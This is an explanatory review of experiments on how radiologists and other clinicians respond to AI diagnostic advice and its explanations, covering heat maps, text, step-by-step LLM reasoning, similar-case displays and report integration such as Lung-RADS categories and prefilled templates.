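In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. Experienced radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

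| | Boxes | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes helped physicians use correct advice. When the advice was wrong, both groups did badly, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Using the formula, overall accuracy is 0.75 · 92.8 + 0.25 · 23.6 = 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical cases. If R and W stayed the same, boxes would remain the better choice unless the AI was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

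The boxes also made physicians quicker to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. Physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful than the other, so a survey would probably not have detected the effect.

Every physician in the experiment worked with AI, so the results can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused. Some cases were hard even with correct advice. For a rib fracture, only 46% of physicians given typical cases as the explanation and 64% of those given boxes were correct when the advice was right. Some wrong suggestions were also easier to reject than others. When the AI misdiagnosed pneumonia as pulmonary venous congestion, 24 of 45 physicians still got it right, but when it misdiagnosed a dislocated collarbone as a pleural plaque, only 12 of 53 did.

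### Text, heat maps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the 85 clinicians mentioned earlier, who preferred explanations in words. They were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was wrong 30% of the time. The clinicians believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the predictions.

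Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, clinicians who had only the text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be mostly correct even if the AI's answer is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a pale area that the AI mistakes for bleeding. Kayser and colleagues used the ratings to sort the explanations into four groups.

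| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Better explanation** | Convincing | Misleading |
| **Worse explanation** | Confusing | Revealing |

The "convincing" and "revealing" explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. In these cases, clinicians with both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone. In the "misleading" and "confusing" cases, clinicians with heat maps were 4.9 points less accurate than those with no explanation.

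Text explanations made clinicians less sensitive to explanation quality. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, clinicians did 6.6 points better with text than with a heat map, because they accepted the advice anyway. When the advice was wrong and the explanation was good, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

An explanation therefore helps most if it is visibly worse when the AI is wrong. A doctor cannot know whether a new system's explanations have this property, but a developer can test for it by having radiologists rate explanations of correct and incorrect predictions separately.

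The clinicians' preference for text was a poor guide to the systems' accuracy. On average, they ranked heat maps last, below having no explanation, and judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### Step-by-step reasoning or a differential diagnosis

A general language model can explain its diagnosis at greater length and in more than one form. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared these forms in an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short case description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead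 of choosing from a list.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, and left its mistakes in:

- **Short answer:** one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis:** the five most likely conditions in order, with a short justification for each.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** one diagnosis, with the findings and arguments that supported it.

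| | Radiologists | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | |
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The AI's accuracy for the differential is based only on the first of the five diagnoses listed. The correct diagnosis was among the five in 80% of cases.

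Of the three kinds of advice, only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved the radiologists' performance over working without AI. Their performance was 7.2 points higher with it than with the short answer, and 9.7 points higher than with the differential diagnosis. They found all three about equally helpful.

When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with a differential agreed with it at least twice as often as the others did. The differential's weak result is surprising because radiologists use this form every day, and doctors learn to consider alternatives so that they don't settle on a diagnosis too early. The table shows how often the radiologists' own diagnosis matched the AI's, or the AI's first choice when it gave a differential.

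| AI's diagnosis | AI's explanation | Short answer | Differential | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and so discourages radiologists from considering others. In one of their cases, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and tumours in the liver and elsewhere. The step-by-step version gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye. The differential put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not list melanoma, so a radiologist who chose from it would have been wrong.

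The researchers also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. The comparison with the differential supports this, but radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time whether they saw the reasoning or a short answer giving only the diagnosis. Mistakes in the reasoning did not put them off either, since they accepted 94.0% of the right diagnoses that came with an incorrect explanation.

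### Why the 12.2 points may not last

Some of the advantage of step-by-step explanations may come from better advice rather than better explanation. GPT-4 diagnosed one more case correctly when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a short answer, and three more than with the first choice in its differential. Each of the 20 cases is worth 5 percentage points, so if nine in ten radiologists follow the AI when it is right, each extra correct diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by up to 4.5 points. The extra diagnoses could therefore account for more than half of the lead over the short answer and all of the lead over the differential.

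Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the other two formats in a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the AI's diagnoses and explanations. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In these matched cases, radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with a differential, 89.6% with a short answer and 77.6% without AI.

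The matched comparison is weak evidence too. Its percentages are consistent with it using only eight of the 20 cases, and the radiologists with AI did so well that the AI was probably right in nearly all of those cases. The comparison therefore suggests that format matters little when the AI is right, but it can't show which format is safest when the AI is wrong.

The figures for wrong advice come from only four cases for step-by-step reasoning and five for the short answer. The AI did not make its mistakes on the same cases in every format, so its mistakes in the differential may have been more tempting. Radiologists could also have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses on their own, and the agreement figures don't separate these from the ones the AI caused.

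Each radiologist saw only one format, and each group had only 23 to 30 people, so one group may have been more skilled by chance. The paper reports that, after adjustment for experience and other characteristics, step-by-step reasoning had a 15.1-point lead over no AI, but its leads over the other two formats were no longer significant at the 5% level.

GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and possibly different ones, which could change how the formats compare. Spitzer and colleagues think a differential might be appropriate for a more accurate model. The case descriptions also sometimes named the main findings. For example, the description of the woman with melanoma mentioned the mass in her eye socket and the ones in her liver. The experiment therefore tested how radiologists interpret findings more than how they detect them, but reading a new scan requires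 both.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

Explanations in the same format can also differ in quality. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases with a language model's suggestions and reasons. The cases included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. GPT-5 produced one set of suggestions from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o produced the other set from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

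The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 means an outcome becomes more likely, and one below 1 means it becomes less likely.

| | Rejecting a right suggestion | Accepting a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasons from the AI | 0.79 | 1.71 |
| More expert reader | Not reported | 0.54 |
| More confident reader | Not reported | 0.80 |

Better reasons reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance. If readers accepted 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that share to 42%.

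In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. The right diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, but the AI suggested a synovial sarcoma. Its reasons, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that extended from the pleura into the space between the ribs and brightened strongly after an injection of contrast dye. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

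This case shows a weakness in the argument that checkable claims are enough. A radiologist could confirm that the nodule's edge, position and brightness were described accurately and still accept the wrong diagnosis, because those features may fit both tumours. A better explanation would name a feature that distinguishes the two tumours, as a colleague might.

An AI can argue well for a wrong diagnosis only if the findings partly fit it, and readers might have chosen that diagnosis without any argument. At least in the design that AuntMinnie describes, Song and colleagues did not give some readers good reasons and others bad reasons for the same wrong answer, so the odds ratio of 1.71 may overstate the effect of the reasons themselves.

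High model confidence was most strongly associated with readers using the advice well, with an odds ratio of 3.82, compared with 2.06 for expertise. Confidence mattered less to the experts. The two sets of suggestions came from different models with different inputs, so the effect of confidence is hard to separate from other differences between them.

### Can a heat map expose a wrong recommendation?

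Two experiments tested this directly and reached opposite results. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used models with a deliberate, systematic bias. Jabbour told MDedge, in *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, that the team ran the study because regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, but nobody had shown that they do.

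Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned more than 450 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states to see six AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not radiologists. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent this drop.

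A heat map can hide a systematic bias, just as it can hide a model's reliance on chest drains. For example, if a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in older patients, its map might still highlight a pale part of the lung.

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, published in *European Radiology*. Six breast radiologists from one centre read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first without AI, then with a BI-RADS-style recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heat map. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the recommendations by one category, which can turn a follow-up into a biopsy.

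Each AI session included 360 readings with an altered recommendation. In half of them, the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist decided first and could then revise the decision.

| Response to an altered recommendation | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice shown first (automation bias) | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
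| Wrongly revised their own decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

On the mammograms with unaltered recommendations, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heat maps. Some or all of that gain could come from the recommendations rather than the heat maps.

The heat maps' effect may also be smaller than it appears in the table. All the radiologists saw them last, after reading the same mammograms twice and spending a whole session with recommendations that were often wrong, so they may have trusted the AI less by then. A second group that used the AI twice without heat maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. The study's adjusted analysis also gives a smaller effect. The counts for automation bias correspond to an odds ratio of 0.38, but the adjusted odds ratio is 0.56, which would reduce a rate of 36.1% to about 24% instead of 17.8%.

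An altered recommendation also differs from a real mistake. The researchers changed the category, but the heat map presumably still came from the original prediction. A faint map beside an alarming category might have made the radiologists suspect an error. A real model's confident false alarm usually provides no such clue, because its map and score match. This may partly explain why Jabbour's biased models were harder to detect.

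AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* notes that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that the AI's error rate was far higher than a clinical system would have. The study is good evidence that AI can lead radiologists to abandon a correct reading, but it does not show how often this happens in screening.

### Rejecting good advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* with 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced participants. This is almost certainly the trial described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), because the design and the number of participants match.

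The participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CTs. They read every case in three separate sessions, once with no AI, once with a prediction alone, and once with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The researchers randomised the order, which avoids the main problem with the mammography study. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

Readers were more accurate with correct AI advice and marks on the scan than when working alone, with an odds ratio of 1.84. At that ratio, a reader who is correct 70% of the time alone would be correct about 81% of the time. The benefit was greatest for difficult cases with bleeding. Reading was not significantly faster, perhaps because readers took time to check the marks.

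Under-reliance caused more mistakes in total than over-reliance, partly because the AI gave right advice four times as often as wrong advice. Suppose a reader rejects 15% of the right advice and follows 40% of the wrong advice. Over 50 cases, the reader would make six mistakes from under-reliance (15% of 40) and four from over-reliance (40% of 10), despite being much more likely to make a mistake when the advice is wrong.

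Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty, and that the AI's marks on the image reduced under-reliance. A doctor who is unsure about a faint bleed may dismiss a prediction alone, but can look again if the AI marks the spot. The researchers still concluded that current explanations are not enough to solve the problem.

*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals, in six settings that included knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. The AI's advice raised average accuracy by only 2 points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice.

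### Why the results conflict

The table sets the main experiments side by side. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy.

| Experiment | Readers and cases | Explanations | AI wrong | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and typical cases | 220 physicians, 8 X-rays each | Box or typical case | 25% | 92.8% correct with boxes, 85.3% with typical cases | 23.6% and 26.1% correct |
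| Kayser and colleagues | 85 non-specialists, 80 X-rays each | None, heat map, text or both | 30% | Text beat heat maps by 6.6 points when the explanation was poor | Text was 6.2 points worse than heat maps |
| Jabbour and colleagues | More than 450 hospital clinicians | None or image-based | Standard and biased models | Standard model with explanations: up 4.4 points | Biased model: down 11.3 points, and explanations did not help |
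| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists, 20 cases each | Short answer, differential or step-by-step | 20–35% | 75–94% agreed with the AI | 63–80% agreed with a differential, 25–31% with the others |
| Song and colleagues | 10 readers, 100 chest cases | Reasons of varying quality | 24% or 73% | Better reasons: fewer rejections | Better reasons: more acceptances |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists, 200 mammograms | None or heat map | 30% altered | 90.1% correct with heat maps, 86.2% without AI | 36.1% followed it without heat maps, 17.8% with them |
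| Gaube and colleagues | 125 readers, 50 head CTs | None or marks on the scan | 20% | Marks improved accuracy over no AI | Did less total harm than rejecting right advice |

Expertise explains some of the differences. A specialist can often tell that a described finding is absent or does not support the diagnosis, while many of Kayser's participants may have had to take the text on trust. In the mammography study, automation bias without heat maps was 41.7% for the least experienced radiologists and 30.0% for the most experienced. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) also found bias at every level of experience, though much less among very experienced readers. But a wrong differential still misled Spitzer's radiologists, despite their expertise. Their cases came from many parts of the body, and an expert on the abdomen may not be an expert on the eye.

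The AI's error rate can change the overall result even if readers behave the same way. In Kayser's experiment, readers scored 6.2 points lower with text than with heat maps when the advice was wrong, which was 30% of the time. A gain of about 2.7 points on the other 70% would have cancelled this out. With an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, the same gain and loss would put text ahead by 0.9 · 2.7 − 0.1 · 6.2 = 1.8 points. Two research teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about text because one used a better model, even though the cases with wrong advice would be just as dangerous in both studies.

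Readers would probably behave differently in a hospital, however. People who see an AI fail every third or fourth time, as in these experiments, have good reason to stay alert. When a system is nearly always right, they get less practice at catching its mistakes, so they could be more likely to accept each wrong answer.

It also matters whether the explanation gives the reader something to check. If the AI marks a spot on a head CT, the reader can look there and see whether there is blood. If it shows a typical X-ray of pneumonia, the reader has to judge how similar that image is to the patient's, which takes longer and is less conclusive. A list of five diagnoses may not include any finding that would rule one out.

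When an AI misses a disease, it gives the reader nothing to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie, and they looked at the images less thoroughly. Experiments that test only wrong diagnoses and false alarms can fail to detect this kind of over-reliance.

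Finally, the experiments use different baselines, which affects how helpful an explanation appears. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Accuracy with the heat map was 6.0 points higher than with no AI, but only 0.8 points higher than with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

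The same caution applies to the 4.4 points in Jabbour's study, the odds ratio of 1.84 for head CTs and the 12.2 points for step-by-step reasoning, because all three compare explained advice with no advice. For step-by-step reasoning, the 7.2-point lead over the short answer is a fairer measure of the explanation's effect, though it isn't adjusted for GPT-4's extra correct diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system can use the comparison with no AI. One that already has the system and is deciding whether to switch on its explanations needs the comparison with unexplained advice, with the results for wrong advice shown separately.

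## How and when results reach the radiologist

The researchers in those experiments controlled what appeared on the screen and when. In a hospital, an AI result passes through several computer systems before a radiologist sees it. A measurement can lose its unit on the way, or the result can arrive after the radiologist has finished reading the scan. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Radiology* that problems at this stage can reduce the benefit of a tool that performs well.

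### Giving each value a name

Suppose a program measures the aorta, the body's main artery, and sends back only a number. *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements* (Mehdiratta, Duda and colleagues, 2025) lists what that number does not specify. It could be in millimetres or centimetres. The program might have measured from front to back or at right angles to the vessel, and may or may not have included the vessel's wall.

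Codes from the RadLex lexicon solve part of this problem. According to *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting*, a report template can map synonyms, and even terms in different languages, to the same RadLex code. A common data element also specifies the question and its allowed answers. RSNA and ACR publish these elements in the online catalogue RadElement, where RDE1220, for example, is liver volume in millilitres. The label and its value are then sent in a DICOM structured report, a data file in the same standard that hospitals use for the images.

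Mehdiratta and colleagues built such a system at the University of Pennsylvania:

1. A model outlines the liver and spleen on a CT scan and measures them.
2. The system stores each measurement under its RadElement code in a DICOM structured report.
3. Commercial software that the hospital already had copies each value into the template field with the same code.
4. The hospital's image archive receives a coloured overlay of the outlines, so the radiologist can check what the model measured.

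In one patient, the liver had an average density of 25 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale) and the spleen had 47. A liver much less dense than the spleen suggests excess fat. The system filled in the numbers, and the radiologist could choose "steatosis" (fatty liver) from a list in the template. Over ten months, the system analysed 3,920 scans, and 8.7% met the criteria for steatosis.

Automatic copying prevents typing errors, but it also copies wrong measurements into the report unchanged. Mehdiratta and colleagues showed that the transfer works in daily practice, but they did not show that it made reports more accurate or quicker to write.

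An empty result needs a label too, because it could mean that the model found nothing or that it never ran. If the screen is blank in both cases, a radiologist could mistake a software failure for a normal result. DICOM's *Chest CAD SR IOD Templates* include a code for the reason a result is empty.

### From a box to a Lung-RADS category

For a hypothetical lung cancer screening CT, the model outputs "nodule, 0.91" and the coordinates of a box 13 pixels wide and 11 pixels high. The radiologist needs a sentence giving the nodule's size, location, change over time and Lung-RADS category.

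The 0.91 is easy to misread. ACR's *Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Chest Radiograph*, which specifies what a nodule detector for X-rays should output, defines this kind of score as the probability that the spot is a true nodule. It lists the probability of cancer as a separate element, with values from 0 to 1 but "percentage" as the unit, so even a standard definition can leave some doubt about what a number means.

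Software calculates the nodule's size by multiplying the box's dimensions in pixels by the pixel spacing stored with the scan. At 0.7 mm per pixel, the box measures 9.1 by 7.7 mm, an average of 8.4 mm. Lung-RADS uses the average of the nodule's long and short axes, which matches the box only if the nodule lines up with the rows and columns of the image. An oval nodule of 10.0 by 5.6 mm has an average of 7.8 mm, but if it lies diagonally, its box is about 8.1 mm on each side. On a first scan, a solid nodule is category 3 below 8 mm and 4A from 8 mm, so using the box would bring this patient back in three months instead of six.

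ACR's *Incidental Pulmonary Nodules CT* specifies the largest diameter instead, which would be 10.0 mm for the same nodule. A developer could follow that definition exactly and still report the wrong value for Lung-RADS.

Size alone does not settle the category. The table applies the 2022 rules to the 8.4 mm nodule.

| What else the radiologist knows | Category | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Completely calcified | 1 | Screening CT in 12 months |
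| Ground-glass throughout | 2 | Screening CT in 12 months |
| Solid, category 4A three months ago, no growth since | 3 | Low-dose CT in 6 months |
| Solid, first screening scan | 4A | Low-dose CT in 3 months, possibly PET/CT |
| Solid, 6.6 mm a year ago | 4B | Further tests, such as a diagnostic CT or biopsy, or a referral |
| Solid, with a spiculated margin | 4X | As for 4B |

ACR's *Lung-RADS* page still lists the 2022 version as current, and *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025) confirms that this version did not change the size thresholds for solid nodules. If the nodule had been found by chance on a CT for another problem, the radiologist would normally use the Fleischner Society's follow-up guidelines.

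Suppose this patient's nodule is solid and measured 6.6 mm 12 months ago. Lung-RADS defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 mm within 12 months, so this nodule's 1.8 mm increase counts as growth. The ACR's specification for CT models defines stability much more strictly, with an "unchanged" option that requires measurements to match to the nearest 0.1 mm. Software using that definition could label a nodule as growing if it went from 8.2 to 8.4 mm, a difference that is probably measurement error.

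The finished sentence could read: "Solid nodule in the right upper lobe, mean diameter 8.4 mm, previously 6.6 mm 12 months ago. Lung-RADS 4B." The model's original output supports only part of it.

| Part of the sentence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Nodule | The model, with a score of 0.91; the radiologist confirms that it is not a vessel or scar |
| 8.4 mm | The model's box and the scan's pixel spacing; the radiologist checks the axes |
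| Right upper lobe | The box's position, once a second program or the radiologist has identified the lobes |
| Solid | The radiologist, or another model |
| Previously 6.6 mm | The prior, after someone has matched the nodule on both scans |
| Lung-RADS 4B | The published rules, applied to all of the above; the radiologist checks for exceptions |

Software can look up the category, but a draft report should mark any part that nobody has checked. While an earlier CT is on its way, the draft should show category 0, not the category for a first scan.

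### Text, score or overlay

A result can appear as a word, a number or a mark on the image. *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) compared combinations of these using a commercial chest X-ray system. Ten radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses.

| Display | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
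| Text, confidence score and overlay | 0.80 |

The text-only display was the only one that differed significantly from no AI. Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with all three elements, so preference was again a poor guide to performance.

The result does not prove that a score or an overlay is harmful. When the score was added to the text, the AUC was 0.05 lower than with no AI, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. The text in this study named a finding without arguing for it, unlike the written explanations in Kayser's experiment. A developer could reasonably show the name of the finding first and let the radiologist open the rest.

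### Before or after the first look

Radiologists who see the AI's answer first may fix on it and look less carefully for anything else, an effect called anchoring. Hiding the answer until they have recorded their own could prevent this. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's results together with the image, while the other had to make a provisional diagnosis first.

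The group that made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI's answer differed, and they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They also found the AI less useful, although the extra step did not slow them down. Seeing the AI's result at the start produced more agreement but only a marginal gain in accuracy, because the radiologists also followed the AI's mistakes. Anchoring was minimal for life-threatening findings.

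Deciding before seeing the AI's advice therefore gives radiologists some protection against bad advice, but they also make less use of good advice. The protection may also be weak. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, deciding first hardly reduced the influence of altered advice. Reopening a decision may have felt like more work to the veterinary radiologists, who had 33 findings to review for each dog, than to the mammography readers, who judged one recommendation.

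A hospital can also use AI after the human reading is complete. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a breast screening programme in which two people read each mammogram without AI. If both considered it normal but the AI flagged it, another reader reviewed the case. This extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The AI's output could not anchor the first two readers' judgements, but the arrangement did not reduce their workload.

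In emergencies, holding the AI result until the end would lose the time it could save. The same review cites a hospital where AI moved CT scans with suspected blood clots in the lungs up the queue, which cut the average time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for patients who had a clot. The radiologist can then tell from a scan's place in the queue that the AI flagged it, even before opening it. That is an acceptable drawback for treating a clot sooner, though a trainee loses the chance to find it unprompted.

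### Similar cases for comparison

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that lets the radiologist check the AI's diagnosis against confirmed cases. If the AI suggests a pleural effusion, the screen shows four other X-rays in which physicians have confirmed one. The radiologist then judges whether the patient's X-ray also shows an effusion. The system retrieves the examples by their diagnosis, so they can justify the AI's answer but can't show how the AI reached it.

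The experiment involved 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each type of display. The AI was right for two-thirds of the X-rays. The last column combines the two results in that proportion.

| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis and similar cases | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| AI diagnosis and optional heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
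| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |

Physicians did best with similar cases, but by only 4 or 5 points when the AI was right, which is well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, they did no better with similar cases than with the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues conclude from the low accuracy on those X-rays that physicians trusted the AI too much. This is weak evidence, because physicians without AI did just as badly on the same X-rays, which were probably hard to begin with.

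The method may also help less than it could because all four examples show the diagnosis the AI suggested, which can make a wrong suggestion look familiar. Adding two confirmed examples of the most likely alternative, such as a collapsed lower lobe, would let the radiologist compare the patient's images with both diagnoses.

### Starting from a prefilled report

A draft report puts the AI's results where the radiologist is about to write. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of six residents and two medical students as they reported on the same 35 chest X-rays in three sessions. The readers typed free text in the first, filled in a template in the second, and corrected a template prefilled by AI in the third.

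| | Free text | Empty template | Prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per X-ray, less experienced readers | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Seconds per X-ray, more experienced readers | 62 | 24 | 19 |

The template accounted for most of the time saved. For the more experienced readers, the AI saved about five seconds more, which was not statistically significant. The AI did improve readers' agreement with the experts, especially among the less experienced. But the AI's own answers scored 0.81, so readers must have changed some correct suggestions. The researchers had told readers the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it.

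The template also led people to concentrate on the areas it asked about and pay less attention to others, including the tops of the lungs. It had no field for a pneumothorax, which often shows at the top of the lung, so a reader could complete every field and still miss one. This problem would exist without AI, but a prefilled template may make it worse because the report already looks finished.

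All the readers used the three methods in the same order on the same X-rays, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They also could not zoom in, dictate or see earlier scans.

### What the time savings mean

In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* (2025), Hong and colleagues had five radiologists review AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. Average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds in the first batch to 19.3 seconds in the last. The radiologists worked with AI drafts throughout, so the fall shows that they got faster at using the drafts, not that the drafts were faster than working without AI. The result is frequently reported, and Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) presents it as time saved by the AI.

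The share of drafts that the radiologists accepted without changes also rose, from 54.6% to 60.2%. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers' warning that the increase did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. Radiologists may have learned which wording differences they could safely ignore, or become less careful. Acceptance was higher for normal X-rays (68.9%) than for abnormal ones (52.6%).

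Other studies did compare work with and without drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites one in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and helped radiologists detect several findings, although the corresponding author worked for the developer. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to produce a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal chest X-rays. A quick report is welcome if the radiologist spent those seconds looking at the image, but the time alone cannot show that.

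Tools that give results without a draft report save less time, and sometimes none. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covered 18,680 chest X-rays in routine practice. Average reading time fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds with AI, but only because radiologists read X-rays faster when the AI found nothing. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after a health screening service introduced AI. Radiologists have to check the AI's result as well as read the scan, and a draft can make up for that extra work by saving them some typing.

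### Combining the AI's judgement with one's own

Suppose a radiologist has studied a chest X-ray and puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 1. The AI then gives a high score, which is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If the score were entirely new evidence, the odds would become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

The AI has analysed the same image, so its score may rest partly on the pale patch that the radiologist has already considered. If the new evidence in the score multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the probability should rise from 50% to 60%. A radiologist who treats the whole score as independent evidence will be too confident, while one who ignores it will stay at 50%.

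In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether radiologists received AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. The predictions tended to improve diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsen them when it was uncertain.

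The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction. That conclusion depends on the display, which gave radiologists probabilities without naming the findings behind them, so they couldn't see which part of the AI's evidence they had already counted. An explanation such as "score based mainly on the right lower opacity" could in principle help them avoid counting that evidence twice, if it accurately reflected how the AI produced the score.

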